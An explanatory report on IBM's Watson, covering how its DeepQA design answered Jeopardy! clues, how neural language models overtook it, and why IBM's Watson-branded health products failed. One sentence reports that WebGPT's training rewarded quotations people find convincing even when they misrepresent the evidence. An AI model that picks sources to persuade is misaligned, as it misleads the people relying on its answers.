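# Why IBM Watson missed the deep learning revolution

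## What was Watson, and how did it answer questions?

Watson was a question-answering computer that IBM Research built between 2007 and 2011 to play Jeopardy!, an American television quiz show. In February 2011 it beat two of the show's greatest champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, and for some years afterwards many people considered it the leading example of artificial intelligence. IBM later gave the same name to many products and services, most of which did not run the quiz machine's software. This report uses "the Jeopardy! system" for the 2011 machine and "the Watson brand" for the name IBM put on what it sold later.

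On Jeopardy! the host reads out a statement as a clue, and the first of three contestants to press a buzzer may respond. A right response adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so good players judge how likely they are to be right before they press. According to PBS's *Watson wins computer beats human trivia champs* (2011), Jennings had won 74 games in a row and Rutter had won more than $3 million in prize money. IBM hosted the contest at its laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, in January 2011, and it aired over three evenings in February. *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* (Markoff, 2011), in the New York Times, gave the running totals: Watson and Rutter were tied at $5,000 after the first evening, with Jennings at $2,000; after the second, Watson had $35,734, Rutter $10,400 and Jennings $4,800; and the final scores were $77,147 for Watson,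 $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

Some of that margin came from the buzzer. When its computed confidence was high, the machine could buzz in as little as 10 milliseconds, and in one round it got in first on 24 of 30 clues. IBM and the producers had also agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or needed spoken instructions. A couple of games are also a tiny sample, as Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues had pointed out in *Building Watson* (2010), the project team's main published account of the system. Their tests on thousands of old clues are much better evidence of what the machine could do than the televised games.

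### A successor to Deep Blue

IBM had benefited from a contest between a person and a machine once before, in 1997, when its chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to IBM's company history page *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, IBM had been looking for another such challenge ever since. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010), a slide presentation with the same title as the paper, lists "The Next Deep Blue" among the project's aims.

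Another aim was to help customers. Companies keep much of what they know in written documents. Ranking documents by popularity helps on the web but does poorly inside a company, where an employee may need a page that hardly anybody reads. Ferrucci and colleagues hoped that a machine that could find exact answers in text and justify them would help in fields such as compliance, health care and customer support.

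Few people at IBM wanted to take on the project. Ferrucci, who led it, recalled in NASA's magazine *ASK* that executives had pitched the idea to people across the company for several years and that most thought it was impossible. His group's feasibility study concluded at the end of 2006 that it would take three to five years.

### Some terms from machine learning

The Jeopardy! system used an older kind of machine learning than the systems that later overtook it. Machine learning fits a program's numerical settings to examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write out the program's behavior by hand. For a long time it relied on feature engineering, in which people designed the measurements (the "features") and the learning procedure only determined how much weight to give each one.

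Deep learning uses neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple, connected numerical units and learn their own features from data. Pretraining means training such a network on a large body of general text before adapting it to a particular task. The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. For each word in a passage, it learns how much to draw on each of the other words. A large language model is a large neural network, usually a transformer, that is pretrained to predict text and can then perform many language tasks, including answering quiz questions.

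### From a clue to a hundred candidates

Before Watson, a four-person IBM team had spent six years on a question-answering program called PIQUANT, which ranked among the top three to five at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public evaluations of search technology. On 500 old Jeopardy! clues, PIQUANT got 13% right. OpenEphyra, an open-source system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, also scored below 15%. The team spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT and put very little effort into OpenEphyra, so more tuning would have raised both figures. The team also spent many months implementing methods from the research literature, without real improvement. Late in 2007, after overhauling nearly everything else, it adopted a new software architecture called DeepQA. The "deep" in the name refers to the analysis of text, not to deep learning.

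IBM built DeepQA on the assumption that no single algorithm could answer such varied questions. The software collects many possible answers, gathers evidence about each one, and scores that evidence with dozens of programs. A trained model then weighs and combines the scores.

The team first had to build a text collection. Watson had no internet connection during play, so they loaded encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauri, news articles, and literary works in advance. An automatic process then enlarged the collection. It started from existing documents, fetched related web pages, split those pages into self-contained passages, and kept the passages that scored as most informative about the original document.

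When a clue came in, the system parsed its grammar and looked for the word that gives the answer's type. In a clue about a "maneuver" that players invented in the 1500s to speed up chess, the answer type is "maneuver" and the answer is castling. The team found 2,500 different answer types in 20,000 clues. The 200 most common covered less than half of the clues, so even complete lists of answers for those types, such as all presidents or all rivers, would have missed more than half. Question analysis also split compound clues. To find the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, the system could first identify the four countries and then substitute them into the clue.

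Watson had to find nearly all its answers in text, because database lookup could answer fewer than 2% of clues. If part of a clue asks for a film starring Robert Redford and Paul Newman, software can turn that part into a formal query for a film database. But translating ordinary language into formal queries "has proven too difficult to do reliably", according to *Finding needles in the haystack*, by Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues.

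The system searched its text, using several queries and more than one search engine, and extracted candidate answers from the results. Titles were a good source of candidates. For a clue about a country singer who went to prison for robbery and received a pardon from Ronald Reagan in 1972, the best-matching encyclopedia article is the one about Merle Haggard, and its title is the answer. This stage produced several hundred candidates. Most were wrong, which did little harm because later stages could weed them out, but those stages could not recover a right answer that this one had missed.

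The team tuned the search until the right answer appeared among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. Even with perfect scoring, Watson could therefore get no more than about 85% right if it answered every question. It could do better on the questions it chose to answer, since it could stay silent on the others. Chu-Carroll and colleagues later reported an only slightly higher figure for the search, 87.17% on 3,344 unseen questions, excluding special types such as rhymes.

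Running every scorer on several hundred candidates would have taken too long, so Watson first narrowed them to roughly 100 using quick tests, such as how likely a candidate was to be the right type. The team called this step soft filtering.

### How the system told Nixon from Ford

For each of those candidates, the system searched again, this time requiring the candidate to appear alongside the words of the clue. This found passages that mentioned the candidate in something like the right context. More than 50 components called scorers then each rated one kind of evidence for the candidate.

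Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Nixon, and one passage the search retrieved reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". One scorer counts the words the clue and passage share, giving more weight to rare words. Another measures the longest similar stretches of text, such as the date. Neither score distinguishes Nixon from Ford, because both names appear in the passage and it matches the clue equally well for either candidate.

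A third scorer can tell Nixon from Ford. It converts the clue and the passage into logical forms, which are diagrams that show terms as points and the grammatical or semantic relationships between them as lines. In the clue, "he" is the person pardoned, and in the passage, Ford pardons Nixon. When the scorer aligns the two diagrams, Nixon matches "he" and Ford does not.

Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and comparing dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. When the question was which country shares Chile's longest land border, a plain search engine favored Bolivia because a border dispute had put the two countries in the news together. Geographical data and closer reading of the passages pointed to Argentina.

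### From many scores to one confidence estimate

Watson merged candidates that referred to the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and pooled their evidence before ranking them. A trained model then turned each candidate's scores into a confidence score, the estimated probability that the answer was right.

The 2010 paper describes the overall shape of this model without settling which learning method it used. IBM's later technical papers do settle it. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, list the methods that the team tried, among them decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks of one or several layers. Regularized logistic regression consistently did better, and that is what the final system used. Its formula is short:

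$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_Mx_M)}}$$

Each *x* is a feature, such as the output of one scorer. Each β is a weight learned from past clues, apart from β₀, which is a learned offset. The outer function squeezes the weighted total into a number between 0 and 1. ("Regularized" means that training penalizes very large weights, so that the model does not lean too hard on accidents in its data.)

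The table below applies that formula to the Nixon clue. For illustration, it uses only three features, with invented scores and weights, and an offset of −4.

| | Weight | Nixon | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sequence matching | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Logical-form alignment | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total, with offset | | 1.1 | −2.1 |
| Confidence estimate | | 0.75 | 0.11 |

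The first two scorers add 1.5 to both totals, so only the third, which has a large weight, separates the candidates. The two estimates do not add up to 1, and need not, because the formula treats each candidate separately. Murdock and Tesauro's *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* explains that Watson then pressed the buzzer if its confidence in the top candidate exceeded a threshold, which a separate game-strategy program computed. A wrong response loses as much money as a right one earns, so an estimate of 0.75 would easily justify pressing the buzzer if nothing else were at stake.

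The real model was far larger. The team trained it on about 25,000 old clues, which yielded 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer, each with 550 features. It ran in seven phases. An early phase threw out hopeless candidates, and a later one re-evaluated only the best five. Unusual kinds of clues, such as puzzles, had their own weights.

Watson's best-known mistake shows how it used its confidence estimates. The final clue of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities", asked for a city with one airport named after a World War II hero and another named after a World War II battle. The answer is Chicago, but Watson responded with Toronto. Ferrucci told Markoff that Watson had given the category title little weight because titles are unreliable guides, and plenty of data under the heading of U.S. cities has countries, people or European cities as the answer. Watson's confidence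 was very low, and it could have passed on an ordinary clue, but every player must respond in the final round.

### Speed and accuracy

All this took about two hours per question on a single processor. IBM cut the time by spreading the work over many processors, which the design made easy. Epstein, Schor and colleagues explain in *Making Watson fast* that a typical deep scorer handled one passage at a time, so thousands of these small jobs could run side by side. On 2,500 processor cores, the time fell to between 3 and 5 seconds. The machine that played the match had 2,880 cores in 90 servers.

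The team judged the system by the share of clues it chose to answer and by its precision, the share of those answers that were right. When the system answered 70% of the clues, its precision was about 70% at the end of 2008 and about 85% by 2010. Past Jeopardy! winners typically got to answer 40% to 50% of a game's clues and were right on 85% to 95% of those. Jennings, on average, answered 62% and was right on 92% of them. The comparison somewhat favors the machine, because the human players had to beat two rivals to the buzzer before they could answer, and the laboratory tests had no buzzer. In practice games against former contestants, the 2010 version won 64% of the time.

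Going from under 15% to this in about three years was remarkable engineering, and it took more than 5,500 experiments averaging about 2,000 processor hours each.

### Neither a rule book nor a neural network

The Jeopardy! system used many hand-written rules, but it learned from training data how far to trust one scorer over another, such as the logical-form scorer over the word counter. People often call the system rule-based, meaning that programmers wrote its knowledge and decisions by hand, which is only partly true. In his slides, Ferrucci counts 6,000 rules in the part of the software that analyzed questions, but he rejects large hand-crafted models of the world as too slow, too narrow and too brittle. *Explaining Watson Polymath Style* (2015) says the system used nearly all the standard techniques of computational linguistics to create scores.

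The opposite mistake is to count Watson as an early success of deep learning. PBS credited the victory to scientists whose computers can "simulate the workings of the human brain". Ferrucci had said that modeling the brain was not the goal. He would not have had time for it anyway, because he had two years to produce a working player, according to McKinsey's *The programmer's dilemma*.

The team tried using neural networks to combine the scores, but logistic regression worked better. The networks received features that people had already designed, so the comparison didn't test deep learning's strength, which is finding features in raw text. The team also retrained its models in more than 7,000 experiments as colleagues kept adding and changing scorers, so it needed a method that worked each time without careful adjustment. Logistic regression has very few settings to adjust, which made it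 a sensible choice for the system IBM was building.

### Would the design transfer?

IBM wanted DeepQA to do more than play Jeopardy!, and in 2008 Ferrucci and colleagues tested it on questions from TREC, which are also factual but much more simply worded. Without adaptation, it got about 35% right. The team then spent just a few weeks adding components from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, two older systems designed for TREC, and retrained the ranking model on TREC questions. Accuracy rose above 60%, while the older systems had each scored below 50% on TREC. In 2010 the team repeated the test with an improved DeepQA, which got 51% right before adaptation and 67% after.

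This result gave IBM reason to think that the design would work on new subjects. But the TREC task was similar to the original one. It was another set of brief factual questions, and it came with ready-made components and a stock of questions with known answers to train on. The test, which the paper itself calls "just one adaptation experiment", could not show how DeepQA would perform on a problem that takes a page to describe, or one on which experts disagree about the answer.

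Ferrucci and colleagues wrote in 2010 that progress on Jeopardy! had slowed in recent months, because the remaining problems were either very difficult or so specialized that solving one helped with few clues. Puzzle clues, for example, made up only 2% to 3% of the total but came in many kinds, from rhymes to Roman numerals. Ferrucci also describes a clue about a man who heard that searchers had found George Mallory's body and told reporters he still thought he was first. The clue never mentions Mount Everest, which is necessary to reach the answer, Edmund Hillary. People had to notice each such gap, think of a way to close it, write the component and test it alongside all the others, and the resulting improvements kept shrinking.

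## Why did neural networks overtake Watson's design?

IBM improved DeepQA by having specialists write new components, whereas developers improve a pretrained neural network mostly by making it larger and training it on more text. Scaling up in this way turned out to be a much better way to make progress, but its advantage took years to appear. As late as 2018, an open-source system modeled on DeepQA still did better than neural networks on one standard set of factual questions.

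### Features people write and features a network learns

According to *Natural Language Processing Advancements By Deep Learning* (Torfi, Shirvani and colleagues, 2020), the older way of processing language starts with slow, careful human analysis of one application. People decide which properties of the text matter and then write programs to extract them. DeepQA fits this description well. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that every new use of DeepQA began with people studying example questions to identify the different kinds. The team then needed suitable sources, often some new components, and questions with known answers for retraining the ranking model.

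Some of this work was bound to achieve little for the effort. The team counted how often clues depended on particular relationships between things, such as one place bordering another, and found that no small group of relationships dominated. A program that reliably recognized the most common ones could have helped with at most about a quarter of clues, and each further relationship would have helped with fewer.

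A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, which training adjusts so that words used in similar contexts end up with similar lists. Older programs often treated every word as a separate symbol, so "ocean" was no closer to "water" than to "fire". A trained network gives "ocean" and "water" similar lists without anyone having to write a thesaurus. Torfi and colleagues also point out that programs that only counted words, ignoring their order, had done surprisingly well at tasks that seemed to need grammar, so a simple representation could match an elaborate one given enough data.

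### The Nixon clue in a language model

Watson distinguished Nixon from Ford with a hand-coded scorer that compared who pardons whom. A language model has no such component, so it has to learn the distinction in training.

T5, a family of language models from Google, learned by filling in gaps. Software removed stretches of words from a huge collection of web text, and the network had to supply them. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, illustrate this with a sentence about the birth of Franklin D. Roosevelt that is missing part of his name. Suppose that the training text also includes "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974", with "Nixon" removed. The network calculates a score *z* for every entry in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

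$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training then changes the network's weights slightly so that "Nixon" would get a higher probability next time. Over billions of such gaps, weights that capture facts reduce the network's errors, and so do weights that capture grammar, such as the difference between pardoning and being pardoned.

Suppose somebody types in the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" and asks who "he" is. The network replaces each word with its list of numbers, and each layer of the transformer updates those numbers using the numbers for the other words. The numbers for "he" can then reflect that this person received the pardon, and "presidentially" and the date narrow down the event. Finally, the network again scores every possible next word. If the vocabulary contained only Nixon, Ford and Carter, with invented scores of 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities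 would be about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. Unlike DeepQA's confidence estimates, these probabilities have to add up to 1 (apart from rounding), so raising one word's probability lowers the total for the others.

This account is simplified. A real model works with pieces of words, and finding where its weights represent the pardon would take a separate investigation. But the model would use the same steps to answer the clues about Cervantes and Chile's border, whereas Watson needed separate programs for dates and geography.

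Making the network larger also improved its answers without anyone writing new components. Roberts and colleagues trained T5 further on questions and answers, then tested it without giving it any documents. On TriviaQA, a collection of questions from quiz-league websites, the share it got right rose from 29.1% with 220 million weights to 35.9% with 770 million, 43.4% with 3 billion and 50.1% with 11 billion.

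People still made useful choices. When the team gave the largest model extra training in filling in only missing names and dates, its score rose to 60.5%, a bigger gain than came from increasing the model's size from 3 billion weights to 11 billion. The team chose what the network trained on but did not have to specify how it should recognize a right answer.

A serious drawback of the method is that T5 cannot show a passage supporting its answer, as Watson could for "Nixon". Roberts and colleagues warn that T5 produces realistic-looking false answers when its confidence is low, that training does not guarantee it will learn any particular fact, and that nobody can directly correct or delete a fact afterwards.

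### In 2017, DeepQA's design was still ahead

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes DrQA, an early neural alternative to Watson built at Stanford and Facebook. DrQA had only two parts. An ordinary search program picked five articles from the roughly five million in the English Wikipedia. A neural network then estimated where in their paragraphs an answer was likely to start and end, and returned the best stretch of text. The network was trained mainly on SQuAD, which has about 87,000 training questions that people wrote about particular Wikipedia paragraphs.

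DrQA still used a few hand-designed features, which the team tested by removing them. The full network scored 78.8 on a measure of overlap with the right answer. Removing grammatical labels, name labels and word frequencies lowered the score by less than a point. Another hand-designed feature marked words that also appeared in the question, much like Watson's word-overlap scorer. A learned feature linked related words such as "car" and "vehicle". Removing either of these two lowered the score to 77.3, but removing both lowered it to 59.4, so the learned feature could almost entirely make up for the loss of the hand-designed one.

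Chen and colleagues compared DrQA with YodaQA, an open-source system modeled on DeepQA. On questions from TREC, YodaQA got 31.3% right and DrQA 25.4%. On WebQuestions, a set of questions from people's web searches, YodaQA got 39.8% and DrQA 20.7%. YodaQA drew on more sources, including Freebase, the database that supplied the answers in WebQuestions. A later neural system, *Weaver* (2018), made good use of up to 25 retrieved documents, while DrQA's performance peaked at 10, but Weaver still trailed YodaQA on WebQuestions.

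YodaQA was also much weaker than the original DeepQA, which had reached 67% on TREC questions in 2010. The gap is large, but it is only a rough guide because the two tests used different selections of questions. DrQA came six years after the match and used neural methods from 2014 and 2015 and training questions published in 2016. A team that had chosen neural networks in 2007 would have had none of these. No neural network of 2011 could have won the match, and IBM's design was a sensible choice for its time.

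### Trivia without a search engine

Neural systems passed YodaQA's score on WebQuestions in 2020. One was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports GPT-3's results without retrieval and without fine-tuning on the question sets, and compares it with RAG, a system that combines a language model with a learned search over 21 million documents.

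| System | Year of result | Source of its answers | Right on WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| YodaQA | by 2017 | Websites, databases and Wikipedia | 39.8% |
| DrQA | 2017 | Wikipedia search and a neural reader | 20.7% |
| T5, 11 billion weights | 2020 | Its weights alone | 37.2% |
| T5, with extra practice on names and dates | 2020 | Its weights alone | 40.8% |
| GPT-3, shown some solved examples | 2020 | Its weights alone | 41.5% |
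| RAG | 2020 | Learned search and a language model | 45.5% |

GPT-3 and T5 had overtaken YodaQA, but not by much. The more important change was that preparing a system for a new kind of question took less work. GPT-3 answered only 14.4% of WebQuestions correctly when given the questions alone, but 41.5% when the prompt also included some solved examples. Nobody had to write a new component or change the model's weights to get this improvement.

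On TriviaQA, which is closer to Jeopardy!, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. RAG, which its developers had trained for the task, got 68.0%. GPT-3 may have memorized some of the answers, since *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) cautions that the model's training text may have included most of the test questions and their answers. On Natural Questions, a set of web searches answered from Wikipedia, GPT-3 got 29.9% and RAG got 44.5%, so looking things up still helped considerably in 2020.

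### Language models on Watson's own ground

*An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT* (O'Leary, 2023) tested Google's Bard and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on clues from the televised contest. Both were about as accurate as Watson on the clues where Watson had been highly confident. But they sometimes gave conflicting answers when given the same clue again. The clues had also been public for 12 years, so the models might have been trained on them.

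David Noever and Forrest McKee of PeopleTec, an Alabama technology company, ran a far larger test in 2026. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* describes how they gave 529,939 clues from 41 seasons of the show to Qwen2.5-14B, a freely downloadable model that fits in a 9-gigabyte file. It had to answer every one. The run took about 4.6 hours on a single graphics processor, and a typical answer took 0.83 seconds.

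To check for memorization, they looked separately at the 8,950 clues that aired from 2025 onward, after the model's training data ended. They also tried Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, on small random samples. Watson's figures in the table come from O'Leary's analysis of the contest.

| System | Clues | Number of clues | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | All seasons | 529,939 | 67.0% |
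| Qwen2.5-14B | Aired from 2025 | 8,950 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Sample from all seasons | 300 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Sample aired from 2025 | 300 | 95% |
| Watson | All contest clues | Two games | 75.4% |
| Watson | Contest clues it chose to attempt | Part of two games | 94.1% |

The small gap between the first two rows is good evidence that Qwen2.5 was not mainly relying on memorized clues. The evidence for Claude is weaker. With 300 clues, chance could move a score by two or three points either way. The 2025 dividing line is also based on Qwen2.5's training data. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer, so some of the newer clues may have been online when Anthropic trained it.

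Watson's two figures are not directly comparable with the rest. The 94.1% counts only the clues Watson answered, while the language models had to answer every clue. The 75.4% covers all the clues, but from only two games. Scoring also differed. The show had human judges, while Noever and McKee used software that compared the wording of each answer with the official one, which can reject right answers. They estimate that a more flexible check would add 3 to 5 points. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 T5 answers that similar software had marked wrong and found that only 62% were wrong. Any picture or sound clues left in the collection would also lower the language models' scores, and Watson's contest had none.

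IBM's own laboratory tests allow a fairer comparison. Ferrucci and colleagues say that DeepQA's 67% on TREC in 2010 was close to its accuracy on Jeopardy! clues it had not seen before. So when Watson had to answer every clue, it was probably right about as often as Qwen2.5, a 9-gigabyte file, is now. But Watson needed 90 servers and years of work by some 20 specialists on this one game, while Qwen2.5 is a general-purpose model that can also play. Qwen2.5 was not cheap to make, since its developers trained it on 18 trillion word pieces, but they only had to do that once for all its uses. Claude's 95% is well above what Watson could have reached, because Watson's search stage found the right answer for only about 85% of clues.

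Noever and McKee think that Jeopardy! became easy mainly because newer models are so good at handling indirect phrasing, which Watson needed many special components to interpret. They point out that Qwen2.5 did almost as well on high-value clues (64%) as on low-value ones (71%). This is only weak support, because high-value clues also tend to ask for more obscure facts, and the test can't separate the effect of obscurity from that of phrasing. Their results by type of clue are more informative. The model got 88% of science clues and 87% of those about places, but 58% of wordplay clues and 48% of final-round clues. Rhymes and anagrams depend on sounds and letters, and a model that processes text in larger pieces has no direct access to either.

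### Would Watson score zero on new clues?

IBM routinely measured Watson on blind test sets, one of them with 12,000 clues, and Watson won the televised match on clues it had never seen. Noever and McKee did not run Watson on the later clues, and they are wrong to argue that "Watson by construction scores zero" on them because IBM had fixed Watson's text collection and scoring model in advance.

New clues do not necessarily require new facts. A clue that aired in 2025 may be about Cervantes, and a text collection from 2010 would be enough to answer it. Watson could not have answered a clue about the 2024 Olympics, but Qwen2.5 has the same limitation, since its weights are also fixed and contain nothing about events after its training. Noever and McKee make a better point when they say that IBM chose Watson's sources with Jeopardy! in mind and trained its ranking model on old clues. That narrowed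 the range of questions Watson could handle, but it did not restrict Watson to questions it had already seen.

### The return of search

Language models that answer from their weights alone cannot cite a source or keep up with the news, so developers soon connected them to search. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) names DeepQA as a notable predecessor of such systems and calls them "more general and conceptually simpler than DeepQA".

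RAG is a good example of this simplicity. One network turns the question into a list of numbers, another does the same for each passage, and the probability of retrieving a passage depends on how well the two lists match:

$$p(\text{passage}\mid\text{query})\propto \exp\big(\text{embed}(\text{passage})\cdot\text{embed}(\text{query})\big)$$

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. A passage can therefore match a question without sharing its words. A language model then writes the answer from the retrieved passages. Its developers train the search and the answering together, so a wrong answer can also lead to corrections in the search. In DeepQA, specialists had to trace an error to the right component and fix it there.

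WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 from OpenAI, used an ordinary search engine instead. It could issue text commands to search, follow links, scroll and save quotations, then write an answer of roughly a paragraph that cited those quotations. It learned the commands from about 6,000 demonstrations by people. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a second network rated highest. DeepQA also ranked candidate answers, but it used hand-designed features, whereas WebGPT's second network learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Human judges preferred WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

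DeepQA's developers were right that a system should look for evidence, consider many possible answers and show its sources. The newer systems dropped the hand-written scorers, but they did not solve the problem of judging evidence. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards a model for picking quotations that people find convincing, even when these do not fairly reflect the evidence. WebGPT also sometimes relied on very poor sources, and one of its answers was that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

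## How did IBM sell Watson, and what went wrong?

The day after the Jeopardy! victory, IBM ran an advertisement about applying Watson's skills to health care, finance, law and academia. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, a New York Times article (Lohr, 2021), reports that Ferrucci was warning his business colleagues to be careful what they promised, because Watson was built for a trivia game and might fail a second-grade reading test. They listened politely, but "it wasn't the marketing message," he recalled. He left IBM in 2012.

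Customers wanted a Watson of their own, but IBM had little to sell them, since DeepQA needed new work from specialists for every new subject. Lohr interviewed more than a dozen current and former IBM managers and scientists. Many blamed the company's early preference for big, difficult projects meant to bring in praise and revenue. They also said executives from services and sales had dominated top management until recently, and that product people might have understood sooner how limited the quiz machine was.

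### One name for many products

IBM's scientists had called their machine DeepJ!, but its marketers renamed it after the company's founder, Thomas Watson Sr. IBM put the name on products for cancer treatment, genetic analysis, customer service and much else. It advertised them with Serena Williams, Bob Dylan and Jon Hamm. The investment bank Jefferies counted more than 200 mentions of Watson in IBM's prepared remarks on its earnings, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wall Street analyst says IBM Watson is 'outgunned' in AI battle* (2017).

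Some of these products did use deep learning. ARK Invest's *How Much Artificial Intelligence Does IBM Watson Have?* (2017) reports that IBM added speech and image recognition to its cloud platform in February 2015, and a month later bought AlchemyAPI, a startup that analyzed text and images with neural networks. So customers could tell very little about a product's technology from the name "Watson".

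It did raise expectations. Cancer doctors at the University of North Carolina had seen the quiz show and assumed they were getting an answer machine. The head of their cancer center told Lohr that the doctors and IBM "talked past each other for about a year". In a 2017 investigation that KQED republished, the medical news site STAT visited a Florida hospital where a doctor described Watson's advice to patients as a "worldwide consultation", although the advice came from doctors at one hospital in New York.

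Other companies used similar branding. Darrow (2017), in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?*, points out that Salesforce had Einstein and that other companies were adding the term "AI" to all their software. But IBM's customers had first met Watson as a machine that seemed able to answer anything, so the later products looked worse than they might have under a duller name.

### Custom work for every client

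Some large companies that looked into Watson found that it was a set of technologies that somebody would have to put together on their premises. Darrow writes that buying it was "more a big integration project than a product purchase". That suited IBM, which had a large consulting business, but not these companies.

*Training IBM Watson using Automatically Generated Question-Answer Pairs* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how much labor it took to train Watson. The team, from Seoul National University and IBM Korea, trained an academic version of Watson on Wikipedia articles about ten countries. Someone first had to supply suitable documents, because Watson worked best with well-organized text and could not interpret diagrams, pictures or mathematical expressions. Six researchers then wrote 400 training questions and 100 test questions. For every training question, a person checked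 the answers Watson returned, picked the best one and marked the passage that contained it.

The team also tested whether generated questions could replace the handwritten ones, using 400 training questions and 100 test questions from a collection that a neural network had generated from a database. The table gives the share of test questions on which Watson's answer exactly matched the expected one.

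| Training questions | Handwritten test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| 400 handwritten | 27% | 7% |
| 400 generated | 17% | 41% |
| Both sets | 34% | 39% |

This was a small university trial with a limited version of the product, so the low scores are weak evidence of what a paying client would have got. The differences within each row are more useful. They show that training on one style of question helped much less with the other, even though both sets were about the same ten countries. A bank's questions and a hospital's differ far more than these two sets did, so IBM could not expect its work for one to help much with the other.

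Consulting can bring in a lot of money without producing a better product. Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing Watson for one client takes $2 million of specialist labor. IBM can bill the client for that labor and make a profit. But if each client's documents and questions are useful only to that client, the hundredth project also needs about $2 million of labor, and the software is hardly better than it was for the first. With a standard product, most of the cost comes before the first sale, and an improvement made for one customer can go to all of them.

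### The MD Anderson project

IBM's best-known project of this kind was with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas. The two signed their first contract in June 2012, according to *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017). The planned system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, would read patients' records and the medical literature, recommend treatments and match patients with clinical trials. Lynda Chin, the professor who led the project, wanted it to raise the standard of cancer care worldwide. A contract term quoted in Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts* would have given IBM about a third of the value the hospital derived from a working system, and at least $450,000 a month.

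The team began with one group of leukemia patients. Eighteen months later, after spending $2.5 million on consultants, it asked for another $14 million to add five more types of leukemia. It later moved to lung cancer. An IBM manager explained the changes by saying the project was still in an "evaluation phase", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*.

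Medical records were very hard for the software to read. Unlike the published text the Jeopardy! system had used, doctors' notes are full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. Chin told STAT that her team spent countless hours on this problem. Then MD Anderson switched to a new electronic records system. The team had configured Watson for the old system and never connected it to the new one, so Watson's information about patients, drugs and trials went out of date.

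IBM ended its support in September 2016, and MD Anderson put the project on hold. By then the hospital had paid about $39 million to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consulting firm PwC for a business plan, according to a University of Texas audit reported by Ars Technica. The $62.1 million total leaves out the hospital's staff time and computers. After four years, no doctor had used the system in regular care, and no other hospital had tried it.

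The auditors mostly criticized the hospital's management. Chin had arranged most of the contracts without competitive bidding. She treated the work as research, which exempted it from the IT department's rules, though the department could have helped with the records problem. The hospital paid invoices whether or not it had received the services, and it spent donations that had not arrived, which left a deficit of $11.59 million. Chin accused the auditors of ignoring her expert judgment.

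The auditors gave no opinion on how well the software worked. Staff told them that in an internal pilot on lung cancer, its recommendations had matched the experts' nearly 90% of the time. IBM called the project a success and said the hospital could probably have deployed it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. But the staff also said that the system needed significant updating before further testing.

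Dinsmore blames poor leadership and doubts that messy records caused the project to fail, because the team probably wouldn't have asked to expand it if the records had been an insurmountable problem. That seems too generous to the team, since people often expand projects that are in trouble. Chin considered a lack of data the biggest obstacle. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients, she said, were too few to show which groups respond to which treatment, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more. Deep learning would not have solved this, because neural networks usually need even more examples. The failure at MD Anderson is therefore good evidence that IBM and the hospital took on too much, but only weak evidence that they chose the wrong kind of AI.

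Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, had recommended starting with narrow demonstrations, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he told Lohr.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM did get a cancer product to market with another partner, the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Watson for Oncology sorted possible treatments into recommended (green), alternative (orange) and not recommended (red), and hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient. IBM's sales staff talked of new approaches to cancer care, but STAT found that the recommendations came entirely from a couple dozen Sloan Kettering doctors.

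STAT's reporters watched five IBM engineers and three cancer specialists train Watson on bladder cancer. The doctors had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. There was little evidence for any option, but they had to choose colors anyway. In later sessions they would go through real cases, again teaching the system which treatments they preferred, not which patients had lived longer. Watson also searched the literature for articles to show beside its advice, but these did not affect the advice.

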